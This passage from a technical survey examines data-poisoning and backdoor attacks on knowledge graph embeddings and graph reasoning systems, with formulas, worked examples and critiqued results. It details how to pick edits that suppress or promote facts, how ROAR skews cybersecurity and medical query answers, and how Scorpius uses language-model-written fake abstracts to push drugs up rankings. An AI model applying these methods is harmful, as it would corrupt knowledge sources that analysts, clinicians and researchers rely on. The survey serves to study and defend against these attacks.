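A temporal knowledge graph attaches a time to each triple, as in (Company A, acquires, Company B, 12 March). In *A Unified Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning Model Towards Interpolation and Extrapolation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish interpolation, which fills in missing facts within the period the graph covers, from extrapolation, which predicts facts after it. Extrapolation methods require strict chronological order, while interpolation methods put less emphasis on order.

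The task limits which dates an attacker can usefully give a false fact. In extrapolation, the fact has to be dated before the prediction. In interpolation, a false fact dated after 12 March could still affect whether the model predicts the acquisition, such as one listing Company A as the seller of one of Company B's products.

*ATPF* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on link prediction in temporal knowledge graphs that first selects which times to alter and then which facts to add or remove. The attack changes the input of a model that the attacker cannot inspect, so it is closer to evasion than to a backdoor. Unlike the four event-stream attacks, it targets chosen links. In the paper's experiments, a single well-placed change was often enough to make the model fail on a target link, whereas the experiments with T-SPEAR and LoReTTA altered up to 30% of the data. This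 difference does not mean that temporal knowledge graphs are inherently more fragile, because spoiling one prediction is a much smaller task than lowering accuracy everywhere.

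## How is a knowledge graph embedding poisoned to promote or suppress a fact?

Liao and colleagues' attack on dated facts changes the input that a trained model uses to make a prediction. Most attacks on knowledge graphs have to change the training data instead, because the most common models, knowledge graph embeddings (KGEs), don't use the graph after training. Like DeepWalk, a KGE learns a vector for each entity, but it also learns one for each relation, and it scores a triple from these vectors alone. Most attacks on KGEs have no trigger, so they are poisoning rather than backdoors.

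### How the models score and rank triples

Three scoring functions recur in the experiments. In each one, h, r and t are the vectors of the head entity, relation and tail entity, and a higher score means a more plausible triple. TransE treats a relation as a step from the head to the tail:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A triple scores 0 if the step lands exactly on the tail, and its score falls the farther from the tail the step lands.

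DistMult multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products:

f(h, r, t) = Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so DistMult has to give (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, capital of, Paris) the same score. ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers:

f(h, r, t) = Re( Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ )

The bar over t reverses the sign of its imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the sum. With one entry per vector, h = 1, r = i and t = i give a score of 1, while swapping the head and tail gives −1. ComplEx can therefore learn relations that hold in only one direction as well as those that hold in both. A fourth common target, ConvE, combines the head and relation in a small neural network before multiplying the result by the tail.

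Training raises the scores of recorded triples and lowers the scores of false ones, which the training procedure makes by replacing a recorded triple's head or tail with another entity. To test (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), the evaluator scores every entity in the graph as the birthplace and notes where Warsaw ranks, then does the same for the head, Marie Curie. The usual "filtered" ranking skips other answers that the graph already records as true.

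The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the same average as for event streams, but the candidates here are all the entities in the graph instead of 100 random ones. Hits@k is the share of test triples for which the right entity ranks among the top k. If four test triples rank 1st, 2nd, 10th and 50th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.405, Hits@1 is 25% and Hits@10 is 75%. MRR mostly measures whether an attack can dislodge answers from the top ranks. In this example, pushing the first triple from 1st to 2nd place lowers the MRR by 0.125, while pushing the last from 50th to 1,000th lowers it by about 0.005.

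### Moving an entity's vector

*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the two earliest attacks, which changes a target triple's score by moving the vector of its head or tail. The attack does not try to move the relation's vector, because that vector depends on far too many triples for a few edits to move it. Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, has over 30 million entities but only 1,345 types of relation.

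The attacker first computes the shift δ in the head's vector that lowers the target's score fastest:

δ = −ε · ∂f(h, r, t)/∂h

where ε sets the size of the step. Reversing the sign gives the shift that promotes the target. The attacker then rates every possible edit involving the head by how well it would support this shift:

benefit of adding (h, r′, t′) = λ₂ f(h + δ, r′, t′) − λ₃ f(h, r′, t′)

benefit of deleting (h, r′, t′) = f(h, r′, t′) − λ₁ f(h + δ, r′, t′)

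The attacker sets the λ weights. A triple is worth adding if it would fit much better after the shift than it does now, and worth deleting if it fits well now but would fit badly afterwards. The attacker makes the edits with the highest benefits, up to a fixed budget.

Take a TransE model with h = (0, 0), r = (1, 0) and t = (1, 0). The target fits perfectly, so moving h in any direction lowers its score equally. Suppose the attacker decides to move h to (−0.5, 0), which would put h + r half a unit away from t. The graph has another relation, r′ = (0, 1), and two entities, A and B, that could be its tail. With every λ set to 1, the benefits are:

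| Tail | Score now | Score after the shift | Benefit of adding | Benefit of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B = (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both tails are equally plausible before the shift, but only A fits after it. If the graph contains neither triple, the attacker should add (h, r′, A). If it contains both, the attacker should delete (h, r′, B).

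How far h moves depends on its other triples. If training minimised squared distances and nothing else moved, h would settle at the average of the positions that fit its triples. If four existing triples fit with h at (0, 0), adding the new one would move h to (−0.1, 0). With forty existing triples, it would move h only to (−0.012, 0).

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 facts from FB15k, a sample of Freebase, and 100 from WN18, which comes from the English word database WordNet. Entities in WN18 have far fewer triples on average than those in FB15k. The researchers attacked TransE, TransR (which adds a separate projection for each relation) and RESCAL (a forerunner of DistMult). The table gives the MRR of the target facts after retraining, with the number of edits per target in brackets.

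| Graph and model | Clean | Direct addition | Direct deletion | Indirect addition | Indirect deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.21 (6) | 0.11 (1) | 0.32 (20) | 0.35 (5) |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.22 (6) | 0.11 (1) | 0.34 (20) | 0.41 (5) |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.30 (6) | 0.02 (1) | 0.39 (20) | 0.38 (5) |
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.24 (8) | 0.19 (4) | 0.23 (60) | 0.22 (20) |
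| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.21 (8) | 0.18 (4) | 0.22 (60) | 0.21 (20) |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.17 (8) | 0.13 (4) | 0.17 (60) | 0.16 (20) |

On WN18, deleting one well-chosen triple per target did more damage than adding six. On FB15k, eight additions chosen by the attack lowered TransE's MRR to 0.24, but eight random additions lowered it to the same value. Choosing the edits for one target took between 0.13 and 14 seconds on a laptop.

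This kind of shift also disturbs the head's other facts, because they all depend on the same vector. Zhang and colleagues report only the ranks of the target facts, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

### Working through neighbouring entities

The indirect attack in the table avoids editing the other facts about Company A, which anyone who suspects the target fact will check first. The attacker instead edits triples around an entity some steps away and relies on retraining to pass the change along.

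For a neighbour e₁ of h, the attacker looks for the shift in e₁ that most increases the advantage of h's new position over its old one. In TransE, if the triple joining h and e₁ already fits, this shift is in the same direction as h's. The attacker repeats the calculation along the path until it reaches the entity to be edited, then rates additions and deletions there with the same benefit formulas.

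Entities with many triples transmit little of the change, for the same reason that a head with forty triples barely moves. The attacker therefore subtracts a penalty from each edit's benefit:

penalty = λ · log(average number of triples + largest number of triples)

Both numbers refer to the entities on the path. The second term keeps one well-connected entity from blocking an otherwise good route.

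Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of facts a defender must check grows exponentially with path length, and that even a defender who found the edits could not tell which fact they were aimed at. Both points are reasonable, but the experiments used only one-step paths. The indirect attacks also needed three to eight times as many edits as the direct ones and had less effect. Random deletions near the target raised TransE's MRR on WN18 from 0.39 to 0.44, which suggests that retraining alone can move these scores by several hundredths, and the indirect deletions moved it by 0.04. This evidence makes it doubtful that an attacker could control a fact from several steps away.

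### Predicting the effect of one edit

The benefit formulas rank edits without predicting how much the target's score will change. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced the other early attack, CRIAGE, which estimates that change without retraining the model. CRIAGE considers only triples that share the target's tail and assumes that only the tail's vector changes.

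In DistMult, let z be the entry-by-entry product of the target's head and relation, and let z′ be the same product for the triple the attacker might add. If φ is the probability that the current model gives the added triple, the tail moves by about

Δt ≈ (1 − φ) · (H + φ(1 − φ) z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ · z′

and the target's score changes by z · Δt. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and measures how firmly the existing data hold the tail in place. The factor 1 − φ means that a triple the model already accepts has little effect.

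Suppose each vector has one entry, with z′ = 1, φ = 0.5 and z = −2. If H is 2, the tail moves by 0.5 / 2.25 = 0.22 and the target's score falls by 0.44. If H is 20, the score falls by only 0.05.

On two graphs small enough to retrain the model for every candidate edit, the estimated ranking of edits had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ranking. Larger graphs have too many candidates to try. YAGO3-10, a graph of general facts with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, allows about 4.5 million additions for a single target. So CRIAGE uses gradients to search for the best vector z′, then uses a neural network to convert it into an actual head and relation.

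Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, found that an attacker can do better with much simpler arithmetic. They used methods for explaining predictions, which identify the training examples that most influenced a given output. These methods suit an attacker because a triple whose removal would ruin a prediction is both a good explanation of it and a good triple to delete. Conversely, *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) treats Zhang and colleagues' deletion attack as an explanation method.

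The simplest version of the attack compares triples by the vectors whose entries the model sums to score them. In DistMult, a triple's vector is h ∘ r ∘ t, where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attacker deletes the neighbouring triple whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the target's.

Cosine similarity is a better guide to which triple to delete than the inner product, which favours long vectors. Suppose the target's vector is (2, 1) and two neighbours have the vectors (4, 2) and (10, −5). The second neighbour has the larger inner product with the target (15 against 10), but the first has the larger cosine (1 against 0.6) and is the better choice because it points in the same direction as the target. On DistMult, a deletion chosen by cosine lowered the targets' MRR to 0.25, while one chosen by inner product lowered it only to 0.89.

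To choose a triple to add, the attacker finds the most influential triple and copies it, replacing one entity with the least similar entity in the graph. If the model relies on the fact that Sam shares an account with Joe, the attacker might add that Sam shares an account with someone quite unlike Joe.

The tests allowed one edit per target and used WN18RR and FB15k-237, versions of WN18 and FB15k without the inverse relations that had made many test facts too easy. Each model had 100 targets, all of which the clean model ranked first, so the MRR started at 1.00. Each cell gives the MRR after a random edit next to the target, followed by the best result from seven ways of measuring influence.

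| Model | Deletion, WN18RR | Addition, WN18RR | Deletion, FB15k-237 | Addition, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| ComplEx | 0.85 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.63 |
| ConvE | 0.82 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.88 | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| TransE | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.71 |

Deletions were very damaging on WN18RR. The average entity there appears in about four triples, compared with about 38 in FB15k-237, so a prediction on WN18RR may depend on only one or two triples. In the same tests, CRIAGE's deletions lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR only to 0.73, and its additions lowered it to 0.98, barely different from the result of random edits.

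The FB15k-237 results make the attacks look more damaging than they were. Deleting 100 random triples from anywhere in the graph, 0.04% of the training data, lowered DistMult's MRR on the targets from 1.00 to 0.68. So few deletions can hardly have caused this drop by themselves. It more likely comes from how Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the targets, which all ranked first in the original model. Retraining gives slightly different vectors each time, so these facts could only keep their rank or fall. The MRR after random edits is therefore a fairer baseline than 1.00, and on FB15k-237 the attacks lowered it only a little further.

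The most damaging of these attacks, like LoReTTA, depends on deletions, which outsiders can rarely make.

### Raising a rival fact

An attacker can push a fact down the ranking by lowering its score or by raising a competitor's. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. For a target (h, r, t), the attacker chooses a false "decoy" (h, r, t′) and adds triples from which the model should infer the decoy.

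Their example is a bank's fraud model that predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe, a mobster. The attacker picks Bob, who is not under suspicion, and uses one of three patterns to persuade the model that Karl is affiliated with Bob:

- Symmetry: add (Bob, affiliated with, Karl), so that the model infers the same relation in reverse.
- Inversion: find a relation that means the opposite of the target relation, as "owned by" does for "owns", and add the triple from Bob to Karl.
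- Composition: add two triples that lead from Karl to Bob through a third entity, such as a bank account.

The attacker can use the trained vectors to choose which relations to use. In TransE, two relations are inverses if their vectors add up to roughly zero, because one step undoes the other. Similarly, r₁ followed by r₂ amounts to r if r₁ + r₂ is close to r. In models that multiply vectors, entry-by-entry products replace these sums, and the product of two inverse relations should be close to 1 in every entry.

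Bhardwaj and colleagues chose decoys in three ways: the entity ranked just below the right answer, the entity least similar to the right answer, or the one for which the model most clearly breaks the pattern. For the last method, if a is the model's probability for the triple to be added and b is its probability for the decoy, the degree to which the pattern holds is

ab − a + 1

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the formula equals 0.19, a clear violation. But DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so for symmetry a and b are always equal and the formula never falls below 0.75. This may be why the method was the weakest of the three for DistMult on WN18RR.

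In tests from 2021, the targets were all the test facts that the clean model ranked in the top ten. The symmetry and inversion attacks added two triples per target, one for each entity, and the composition attack added four. The table shows the targets' MRR, using the best of the three decoy methods for each pattern. "Vector shift" is Zhang and colleagues' direct addition attack. CRIAGE does not apply to ComplEx or TransE.

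| Graph and model | Clean | Vector shift | CRIAGE | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.76 | – | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.36 | 0.24 | – | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
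| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.51 | – | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.57 | – | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Only symmetry worked on every model and both graphs. It lowered MRR by 33% to 37% on WN18RR and by 16% to 25% on FB15k-237, although in two of the eight cases it only tied with the vector shift.

DistMult is vulnerable because it gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so adding (Bob, affiliated with, Karl) has the same effect on the score as adding the decoy itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not allow the attacker to add the decoy, because the filtered ranking would then skip it as a known fact and the target would not appear to fall. Adding the reversed triple gets around this restriction. A real attacker would not face the restriction and could add the decoy directly.

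ComplEx and ConvE can give the two directions of a relation different scores, but Bhardwaj and colleagues say the scores are often similar. This may be partly because WN18RR includes relations that hold both ways, such as "derivationally related form", which links words like "act" and "action".

The symmetry attack works for a different reason in TransE. The added triple (t′, r, h) fits when h = t′ + r. The decoy needs h + r = t′, but h + r is then t′ + 2r, so the decoy misses by twice the length of r and gets no support unless r is close to zero. Instead, the added triple moves h away from its old position, which makes the target fit worse, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also note. The symmetry attack therefore amounts to a vector shift here, and on WN18RR the two attacks lowered the MRR by the same amount.

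Inversion failed mainly because both graphs lack inverse relations, so the model had no inversion pattern to learn. On the older WN18, which keeps them, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, while symmetry lowered it to 0.89. Composition backfired on TransE, raising the targets' MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.53. The decoys' MRR rose too, so the added chains seem to have helped the model learn the graph as a whole.

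### Promoting a false fact

A seller who wants a product to appear in search results, or a company that wants a false link to a respected partner, needs to promote a fact, not just suppress one. A single shift in an embedding can do both. In the worked TransE example, moving h to (−0.5, 0) puts h + r at (0.5, 0). If a false tail is at exactly that point, the shift makes the false fact fit perfectly and the true one fit worse, so the two swap places in the ranking.

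An attacker can poison a knowledge graph embedding by making other edits to the graph that lead the model to predict the false fact. This is harder to undo than adding the false fact directly, because anyone who looked up a directly added fact would find the entry and could delete it.

There is much less evidence on promotion than on suppression. Zhang and colleagues define their attack for both purposes but tested only suppression. The most relevant test is a version of CRIAGE that leaves the true fact alone and raises the false fact ranked just below it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured Hits@1 over whole test sets in 2019:

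| Attack on DistMult | YAGO3-10, Hits@1 (%) | WN18, Hits@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 93.1 |
| Random false fact | 34.9 | 91.1 |
| Lower the true fact | 29.1 | 86.4 |
| Raise the false runner-up | 27.7 | 79.2 |

Promoting the false fact did more damage than suppressing the true one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reason that a false fact is easier to move because the graph contains no evidence for it. However, they measured how often the true fact lost the top rank, not how often the chosen false fact replaced it.

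Choosing the stronger of the two methods for each target lowered Hits@1 by 10.1 points on YAGO3-10 and 15.2 on WN18. Pezeshkpour and colleagues highlight much larger drops of 50.7 and 27.3 points, but these were measured on the 100 facts per graph that the model ranked first by the narrowest margins. Random false facts alone lowered Hits@1 by 12.4 and 9.6 points on those targets.

The facts that CRIAGE adds also tend to make little sense. Most of them attach the target's tail to a relation meant for another type of entity, as if a city had a spouse. *MaSS* (You, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that earlier attacks would fail in the real world because of this weakness and because they assume the attacker can inspect the model. Its attack works without knowledge of the model and takes the meaning of the added facts into account. It inserts "indicative paths", which resemble the composition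 attack in using connected facts.

### Attacks without a target

The targeted attacks all assume that the attacker knows which facts matter, and most also need the trained vectors. By contrast, the attacker in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sees only the training graph and tries to make predictions worse in general.

The attack first extracts logical rules from the graph, such as "if a person was born in a city and the city is in a country, the person was born in that country", and each rule has a confidence value. For deletions, the attacker finds the triples in the graph that the most reliable rules would predict, combines the confidence values of the rules that predict each triple, and deletes the triples with the highest combined values. This leaves fewer examples from which a model could learn those rules.

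To choose which triples to add, the attacker takes the least reliable rules and corrupts them further by swapping one relation for another that often occurs with the same entities. Replacing "born in" with "studied in" gives the false rule that people were born in the country where they studied. The attacker applies such rules to the graph and adds a sample of the resulting triples.

Zhao and colleagues altered 10% of the training triples, about 8,700 in WN18RR and 27,200 in FB15k-237. The models they tested included CompGCN, a graph neural network that averages over neighbours, and RNNLogic and NCRL, which learn rules to predict facts. The table gives Hits@10 on WN18RR in per cent.

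| Model | Clean | Random deletion | Rule-guided deletion | Random addition | Rule-guided addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.9 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 43.2 |
| DistMult | 52.9 | 48.3 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 |
| CompGCN | 53.8 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| RNNLogic | 52.5 | 46.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| NCRL | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 53.0 | 43.7 |

The attack harmed the models that learn rules most, though deletions did not harm NCRL on this graph. For the five models that don't learn rules, rule-guided deletion on FB15k-237 lowered Hits@10 by at most 1.1 points more than random deletion, so the choice of triples made little difference once so much data was gone.

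As with dated facts, targeted attacks need far fewer edits than untargeted ones because they have a much narrower goal. Bhardwaj and colleagues made 100 deletions on WN18RR, about 0.1% of the graph. Zhao and colleagues also adapted two of the attribution attacks for untargeted use by aiming them at random training facts. On WN18RR, the deletions these attacks chose did less damage to most models than random deletions did. A method that identifies the support for one fact is little help in finding what supports the whole graph.

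Recent work has moved towards language models. *LLMAtKGE* (2025) attacks KGEs with large language models, which can also explain their choices. *RAG Safety* (2025) moves from embeddings to systems in which a language model looks up facts in a knowledge graph before answering. A false triple can affect these answers without any retraining. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) describes the attack closest to one with a trigger, in which the attacker adds false facts that misdirect only queries containing a chosen pattern.

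## Can a poisoned knowledge graph fail only on chosen queries?

An ordinary query to a knowledge graph embedding, such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?), contains one entity and one relation, and queries differ only in these two parts. The model answers from stored vectors alone, so a node or edge added after training has no effect until someone retrains the model, and an attacker has nowhere to attach a trigger.

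An attacker can still make the failure conditional. The attacker can pick a condition that some queries already meet, such as mentioning a certain product, and poison the graph so that those queries get a wrong answer. Alternatively, the attacker can make the model react to a pattern that ordinary queries lack, and insert that pattern when needed. Papers call both the condition and the pattern a "trigger", but only the inserted pattern makes a backdoor in the sense used for links. As with links, ordinary checks can expose the wrong answers unless those answers depend on an inserted pattern.

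### Queries with several conditions

ROAR, first named in *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, attacks systems that answer multi-part questions. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a security analyst who wants to stop a piece of malware. The analyst knows that it targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic.

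The system starts from the two known entities, BusyBox and DDoS. It computes one vector for "malware that targets BusyBox" and another for "malware that launches DDoS attacks", and combines them into a vector for malware that does both. It then uses the combined vector to compute a vector for the remedy, and returns the entities whose vectors are closest. Trained neural networks perform each step, so the system can answer even when some facts are missing from the graph.

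The attacker chooses a pattern, such as "targets BusyBox, and is mitigated by", and an answer, such as "reset the credentials". Every query that contains the pattern is a target query, whatever else it contains. Resetting credentials works against the Mirai malware but not against Brickerbot, so an analyst dealing with Brickerbot would get useless advice.

### How added facts steer the answer

The attacker first builds a surrogate system from a partial copy of the graph. Within it, the attacker looks for new vectors for the entities named in the pattern and for their neighbours, while all other vectors stay fixed. The best vectors minimise

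L = average D(q, a*) over target queries + λ · average D(q, correct answer) over other queries

where D is the distance between a query's vector and an answer's vector, a* is the attacker's answer, and λ sets how much the other queries count. Unlike the second term in Dyn-Backdoor's loss, ROAR's measures side effects on the queries that the attacker wants to leave alone, which is closer to what stealth requires.

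The attacker can publish facts but not vectors, so the last step is to search for false facts that would pull the entities towards the new vectors. The search considers only relations that already occur between entities of the same kinds. A fact linking a piece of malware to an attack it launched passes this test, but many of the facts that CRIAGE adds would not. By default the attacker adds the 100 best-fitting facts, about 0.01% of the facts in the cybersecurity graph and 0.002% of those in the medical one.

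The attack became less successful when the number of facts rose to 200, probably because the search picks each fact separately and some of them counteract each other.

### Results on target queries and on others

In 2023, Xi and colleagues tested ROAR on a cybersecurity graph with 178,000 entities, a medical graph with 85,000, and versions of Freebase and WordNet. They attacked three kinds of system, which represented queries as points, boxes or probability distributions. The attacker's copy of each graph held half of its facts, or 70% for the cybersecurity graph. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared in the top five for target queries (Hits@5, in per cent). "Added evidence" is a separate method that changes the query instead of the graph. The last column gives the fall in Hits@5 on other queries, in percentage points, when the attacker used only false facts.

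| Query mentions | Attacker's answer | Before | False facts | Added evidence | Both | Fall on other queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome (vulnerability) | Bypass a restriction | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 | 1 |
| Google Chrome (mitigation) | Download new Chrome release | 4 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Sore throat (diagnosis) | Cold | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 | 0 |
| Sore throat (treatment) | Throat lozenges | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 1 |
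| Doctor of Medicine (Freebase) | *The Communist Manifesto* | 0 | 62 | 73 | 88 | 4 |
| United Kingdom (WordNet) | United States | 0 | 50 | 85 | 86 | 1 |

A poisoned graph can fail mostly on chosen queries. False facts alone put the attacker's answer in the top five 58% of the time on average, while scores on other queries fell by at most four points. Xi and colleagues highlight a success rate of 97%, but that is the best of six cases, counts any place in the top five, and requires the attacker to change both the graph and the query. The mean reciprocal rank in that case was 0.71, so the attacker's answer, throat lozenges, could have ranked first for at most about 65% of the queries.

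Xi and colleagues adapted two older poisoning attacks on triples, the vector-shift and inference-pattern attacks, and both did much worse. The better of them put the attacker's answer in the top five at most 36% of the time, and both did more damage to other queries. They pull the entity in the pattern towards the attacker's answer regardless of which queries that entity appears in.

Xi and colleagues report side effects only as an average over all queries without the pattern, and most of those queries probably have nothing to do with Google Chrome or sore throats. The false facts all attach to the entities in the pattern or to related ones, so any side effects should be concentrated around those entities, and the average could hide them. A harder test would use queries about other browsers, or about Chrome through a different relation.

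The attack worked less well on queries with more conditions, because each extra condition pulls the result towards the correct answer. Real systems combine conditions with a trained network, but suppose for simplicity that the system averages the vectors of n conditions. All of them initially equal the correct answer's vector, and the attacker's answer is one unit away. Moving one condition's vector by d towards the attacker's answer moves the average by d/n. The average is closer to the attacker's answer when d/n exceeds 0.5, so d must exceed 1 with two conditions and 1.5 with three.

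Another version of ROAR only tries to make target queries fail, without promoting a chosen answer. False facts lowered the Hits@5 of the correct answers from 98% to 72% for Chrome vulnerabilities, but only from 78% to 68% for sore-throat treatments. Xi and colleagues suggest that treatments were easy to promote but hard to displace because each one is connected to about 16 diagnoses on average in the medical graph.

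The attacker needs a copy of a substantial part of the graph. On Freebase and WordNet, an attacker with half of the facts scored less than 15 points lower on Hits@5 than one with all of them, but success fell sharply once the copy held less than about 30%. An outsider could get such a copy by stealing the graph through its query interface, an attack studied in *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (2025).

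The attacker also needs to know the target system's type. When the surrogate was of a different type from the target, the gain from false facts fell from 50 points to 14 for vulnerabilities and from 76 to 50 for treatments. Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers between systems. That is fair for treatments, but the attack lost most of its effect for vulnerabilities.

### Changing the question instead of the graph

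An attacker who cannot edit the graph may still be able to influence the queries people make. For example, a malware author could give a program an extra behaviour so that an analyst who observes it includes it in the query. Xi and colleagues call this query misguiding. The attacker can add evidence to a query but not remove it, and the default limit is two added pieces per query.

Adding evidence to the queries did better than adding false facts to the graph in all six cases, because the attacker can choose different evidence for each query but has to use the same 100 false facts for all of them. It also cannot harm other queries, since the graph and the model don't change. But the experiments put the evidence straight into the queries. A real malware author would have to build a working program that shows the behaviour, and the analyst would have to notice it and decide to include it.

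Xi and colleagues describe all three versions as backdoor attacks. By the definitions used for links, the version with false facts is poisoning, because the user supplies the pattern and the attacker does nothing after the graph is built. The version with added evidence is evasion, because it doesn't change the model. The combined version resembles a backdoor because it has one action before the query and one during it, but the poisoned system already gives many wrong answers without the added evidence, so the evidence strengthens the attack rather than triggering it.

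### False facts that arrive as text

ROAR assumes that false facts can get into the graph. Many graphs take their facts from text automatically, so the attacker may only need to publish a document. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Scorpius, a system designed to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

The attack targeted a graph built from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. The graph contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software finds the drugs, diseases and genes named in each sentence and infers the relation between them from the grammar. A knowledge graph embedding then ranks all the drugs for a given disease. Researchers use such rankings to look for new uses of existing drugs.

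Scorpius first selects a false link by multiplying two scores, one for how much the link should raise the drug's rank and one for how plausible it already is under the embedding. The link does not have to connect the drug to the disease, so someone who looked up that pair might find nothing wrong. Language models then write an abstract that states the link, and the abstract is added to the millions of real ones.

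Before testing the whole system, Yang and colleagues tested the two weaknesses it depends on. They added a single link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph and retrained three embedding models, DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx. The share of drugs ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments did not allow this kind of direct insertion. A model is expected to rank a fact highly after training on it, yet more than a third of the drugs stayed outside the top ten.

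They then checked whether software would extract a false link from text. For 2,000 unconnected drug–disease pairs, they took a real abstract and swapped in the names of the drug and the disease. Each of four extraction methods connected at least 30% of the pairs. One document can be enough partly because the graph keeps the most common relation when sentences imply different relations between the same two entities. If no earlier paper has linked them, the false sentence is the only one counted.

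The full test paired each of 80 drugs that appear often in the literature with five random diseases, giving 400 pairs. Yang and colleagues report that one abstract moved 71.3% of pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This percentage is hard to interpret because it is higher than the 64.3% from inserting a link directly, which they treat as an upper limit on what an abstract can achieve. The two figures probably have different bases. They also tested three settings of a filter that removes suspicious links, but the main text does not connect the 71.3% to any of them. Drugs rose substantially in the ranking under the low and medium settings but much less under the high one, which also discards many real links.

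Graphs built from preprints were easier to poison than graphs of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Rare and new drugs were more vulnerable than common ones, which fits the results for entities with few facts in other knowledge graphs. The main test used common drugs, so it may understate the risk to rare and new ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison. Memariani and co-authors likewise found in 2026 that the effect of altered triples depends on both the graph's structure and the embedding model.

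Yang and colleagues ran all of this offline and did not submit any false papers. They used only abstracts and ignored publication dates, although they expect fast-moving topics to be easier targets. Their system also chose its wording using the same extraction rules that built the graph, and an outsider might not know those rules. A higher rank does not mean that a scientist would be misled, since anyone considering a drug would presumably look for the evidence behind it.

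Later work shows that an attacker can do damage by slightly rewording source texts, without writing a new document. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), such changes damaged the graphs that two systems extracted from the texts, and the systems' accuracy in answering questions fell from 95% to 50% and from 90% to 45%. These figures measure general damage to answers, not the promotion of a particular relation.

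### The search for a true backdoor

As of October 2026, no published attack appears to plant an inserted trigger in a model that scores knowledge graph triples. The closest examples each lack one part of the definition.

*BadSKP* (2026) attacks language models that receive part of a knowledge graph as vectors along with the user's question. The attacker chooses a trigger entity and adds nodes with misleading descriptions to the part of the graph the system retrieves for that entity. This changes the answers to questions about the entity, but not the scores of any triples. In one of the two settings, the model has not learned a backdoor.

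*Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) inserts a trigger into a graph with several types of relation, but it changes a node's predicted class rather than a predicted link. The attacker joins the victim node to a fixed trigger node with a single edge. A trigger node with few connections works best, because other neighbours dilute the signal. The same approach might work on a knowledge graph model such as CompGCN, which computes vectors from neighbouring facts. An added fact could serve as the trigger if the operator recomputed the vectors afterwards.

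The closest match, judged by what the model predicts, comes from image recognition. A scene graph model turns an image into triples such as (man, riding, horse). In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026), a trigger in the image makes the model predict a chosen relation between chosen objects. Training raises that relation's score for the chosen pairs when the trigger is present. It lowers the score for the same pairs in clean images, and for all other pairs in images with the trigger. This is a true backdoor in relation prediction, but the model's input is an image rather than a knowledge graph.

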